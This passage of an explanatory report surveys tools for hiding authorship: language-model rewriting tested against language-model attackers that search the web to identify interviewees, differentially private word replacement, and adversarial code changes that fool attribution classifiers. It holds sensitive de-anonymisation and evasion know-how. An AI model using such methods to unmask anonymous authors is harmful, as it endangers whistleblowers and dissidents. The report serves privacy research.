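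StyleRemix, one of the rewriting tools that Pham and colleagues tried on chatbot prompts, hid few users because it changes a prompt's style but keeps its subject. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) instead leaves the style alone and replaces names, addresses and similar details with realistic fakes, then puts the real ones back into the chatbot's answer. By an automatic measure of similarity, the altered prompts kept 95% of the original meaning, compared with 82% when blank labels replaced the details. In 100 trials, a language model recovered none of the real values. The trials did not measure whether the rest of the prompt gave away who had written it.

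### Rewriting against a simulated attacker

A person who asks a chatbot to anonymise a text cannot know which details would let someone identify her with a search engine. In 2025, Robin Staab and colleagues proposed using a language model as the attacker. The model reads the text and tries to infer eight attributes of its author: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. A model then rewrites the passages that revealed these attributes, and the two steps repeat.

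Li, Wen and Li built on this in AURA, which has three stages:

1. A model with web search looks for other attributes that could identify this particular person, such as an unusual laboratory method, and adds them to the eight.
2. The inferring and rewriting steps run as before. AURA then compares the result with the original, and treats every passage that changed as risky.
3. It restores the rest of the original, writes several possible replacements for the risky passages, and picks the version that reveals least. If two are equally safe, it takes the one that preserves more of the content.

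The researchers tested the rewriting tools on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews that an earlier attack had traced to one person or a few co-authors. Three models with web search tried to identify each interviewee from the rewritten text, and an attack succeeded if any name it returned was right. To measure how much information the rewriting preserved, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee's background with their statements about work and AI. A fourth model then checked how many of the 4,758 pairs it could still recover.

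| Method | Identified by GPT-5.1 | Identified by GPT-5.4-mini | Identified by Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio (removes names, dates and places) | 26 | 40 | 27 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| Staab's anonymiser | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight attributes only | 8 | 14 | 10 | 72.7% |
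| AURA, with added attributes | 4 | 6 | 0 | 72.0% |

Twice as many interviewees were exposed with the detailed instructions as with the short ones. The detailed instructions told the model what to preserve as well as what to change, and it seems to have preserved clues to their identity too.

The last three rows show that AURA's extra protection came from its longer list of attributes. With the same eight attributes, it protected people about as well as Staab's tool and kept 6.4 percentage points more of the content, though the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 13. An open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B, did about as well with the longer list and kept 76% of the content, so a cautious author could do the rewriting on her own computer. The search for extra attributes still needs the web, and queries about her own draft could reveal who wrote it.

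These tools guard against an attacker who looks up facts. AURA keeps so much content because it restores, word for word, every passage it classifies as safe, but those passages also keep the author's style. An employer with years of the author's e-mail could still compare it with those passages. The experiment didn't test that kind of attack.

### Rewriting with a mathematical guarantee

Staab's tool and AURA have only test results behind them. Differentially private rewriting sets a limit on what any attacker can learn, however clever. In the most common version, software replaces each word of a text with one that it picks at random. It sets the odds so that, for any two words a and b that the author might have typed, and any word y that might come out,

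probability of y if she typed a ≤ e^epsilon × probability of y if she typed b

If epsilon is small, someone who sees y learns little about what she typed. The two probabilities differ by a factor of at most about 2.7 when epsilon is 1, but the factor can reach about 22,000 when epsilon is 10.

Suppose software either keeps the author's word or replaces it with another from a vocabulary of 10,000, with every replacement equally likely. At an epsilon of 1, it can keep the original only about once in 3,700 words. DP-MLM, which Pham and colleagues also tested, uses a language model to favour replacements that fit the sentence, but it still loses content as privacy increases. Li, Wen and Li ran it on the same 53 interviews. At an epsilon of 10 per word, nobody could identify any interviewee, but none of the content survived. At 140, the three attackers identified between 4 and 10 people, and 59%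 of the content survived. AURA did better on both measures. An epsilon of 140 also gives no meaningful guarantee, because it allows the probabilities to differ by a factor with 61 digits.

The per-word epsilons add up over a text. At an epsilon of 1 per word, a post of 500 words has a total epsilon of 500, and a hundred such posts have a total of 50,000. To keep the total for all hundred posts at 1, the software would need an epsilon of 0.00002 per word, which would make its output almost random. The guarantee also applies only between texts of equal length, so it doesn't hide how much an author writes.

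A differential privacy guarantee can cover a whole document, so that any given output is almost equally likely whatever the author wrote. But with an epsilon of 1, the published version carries less than one bit of information about the original, too little to convey its message. The guarantee also weakens with each post, and after a hundred posts at that setting the total epsilon is 100.

These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn far less than the limit allows. But an attacker who has a long history of someone's posts can combine many weak clues. For example, if each rewritten post hints faintly at beekeeping and a town in Ohio, the random replacements vary from post to post while the same hints recur.

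### Changing code but not what it does

Code is in one way easier to disguise than prose, because a programmer can test whether a rewritten program still gives the same results. These two fragments add up the same numbers:

```
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) total += x[i];
```

```
int i = 0;
while (i < n) { total += x[i]; i++; }
```

Two programs that do the same thing can have different syntax trees, and the best attribution methods rely heavily on such differences. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, wrote 36 automatic changes that alter a program's code but not what it does. Some swap one type of loop for another or move a block of code into its own function. Others change a variable's type or name, or replace one standard printing command with another.

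The researchers chose among the possible changes with a search method from game-playing programs. The software tries many short sequences of changes, sends each resulting file to the attribution program and records the scores. It then makes the most promising first change and searches again from there, until the attribution program names the wrong person. The method requires access only to the scores, not to the attribution program's inner workings.

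They tested this on 204 contestants from Google Code Jam, each with eight files, after running a formatter over all the code.

| Attribution method | Correct before | Correct after | Successfully imitates a chosen programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (the 2015 method) | 90% | 1% | 77% |
| Neural network | 88% | 1% | 81% |

The files averaged 74 lines, and most disguises changed fewer than five. The programs still solved the contest's test cases, and 15 people who tried to tell altered files from originals were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To imitate a particular programmer, the software had two sample files by that person, but it still succeeded about 70% of the time without them.

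A dissident can't see how the police's attribution program scores their drafts. Quiring and colleagues therefore also tried imitating other programmers using a stand-in program, trained on different files written by the same programmers. The success rate against the real program fell to 52%. They also point out that misleading a classifier doesn't necessarily make an author anonymous, because the true author may only drop from first place to second, and an investigator who checks the top five names would still find them.

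A follow-up, *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022), measures protection by how evenly suspicion falls on a group of programmers, from 0 (no protection) to 1 (everyone is equally likely). In tests with 30 programmers, three kinds of disguise looked strong at first, but attribution was still up to 24% accurate on code from Tigress, a tool that scrambles programs heavily, compared with 3% for a random guess. The score came close to 1 only after the researchers repeatedly found and removed the clues the classifier relied on. Scrambled code is also impractical for open-source volunteers, whose colleagues have to read it.

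### The attacker moves second

An attacker can train on disguised code too. *RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave attribution models extra training files in which software had altered the programmer's style or made one person's code look like another's. It also trained random parts of each network separately, so that the network wouldn't depend on a few easily forged features. The paper tested two disguises against a neural network before and after this retraining, using code from the same 204 contestants.

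| Disguise | Fools the network before | Fools it after |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the file in other programmers' styles | 94.8% | 15.0% |
| Search for up to three changes that mislead the network | 87.7% | 58.3% |

Retraining also raised the network's accuracy on undisguised files from 88% to 92%, although a second attribution method fell from 85% to 68%. The search lost less of its effectiveness than the simple rewrite because it adapts to the retrained network, but it took about 40 minutes per file, compared with 1.5 seconds. The retraining used the same kinds of changes as the simple rewrite, so a disguise that uses other kinds might still work. An attacker can also undo many disguises by converting all code to one standard form before comparing it, an approach that Pordanesh and Tan mention.

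A programmer who learns that attackers have retrained their models can disguise her next program better, but she can't protect the ones she has already published. Once a text or program is public, anyone may have copied it, so its original disguise has to withstand every later model. After Presidio removed the names from a set of interviews, GPT-5.1 identified 26 people and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40 from the same texts. An author who had tested her draft only on GPT-5.1 would have underestimated the risk of being identified. Li, Wen and Li accept that their results don't establish protection against future models.

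The risk of being identified grows with the number of texts someone publishes. Even when AURA used its longer list of attributes, GPT-5.4-mini could still identify 6 of the 53 interviewees. If someone published ten such texts, each with an independent 11% risk, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one identified them. The 53 interviewees were already unusually easy to identify, so the risk for an ordinary post should be lower. But one identified post can expose everything else under the same pseudonym.

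An author is also slightly harder to identify because her style drifts over the years, as happened in the German fan fiction reviews. This doesn't help her if the attacker has signed writing from the same year as the anonymous text.

### When the content gives the author away

The value of a stylistic disguise depends on how far the content has already narrowed the search. Brennan and colleagues imagine an employee who publishes an anonymous letter about abuses at a company of about 100 people. Her boss collects 6,500 words by each employee and looks for the closest match. Picking one person out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits of information. If the letter describes events that only five people knew about, the content supplies 4.3 bits, and the style only needs to supply the remaining 2.3.

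In the replication with five candidates, the program identified the writer 49% of the time without a disguise and 29% of the time when writers hid their style, compared with 20% for a random guess. The disguise removed about two thirds of the program's advantage over guessing, but the boss would still have only five suspects. If the writer was the only employee at a meeting she describes, changing her style would not protect her. She would do better to leave out the meeting or describe it in a way that fits more people.

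Language models make anonymous authors easier to identify because they can use clues in the content that a boss would miss, such as the work a peer reviewer cites. Rewording the text with AI leaves most of those clues in place.

A disguise can still help if the letter's content raises suspicion but doesn't prove who wrote it. A boss who suspects the writer because of what the letter describes might treat a match in style as confirmation, and the disguise makes that match less likely. But suspicion may then fall on someone else. With five candidates, the program in the replication attributed 71% of the disguised essays to the wrong person, compared with 51% of the undisguised ones. Imitating a particular colleague makes that colleague more likely to be blamed.
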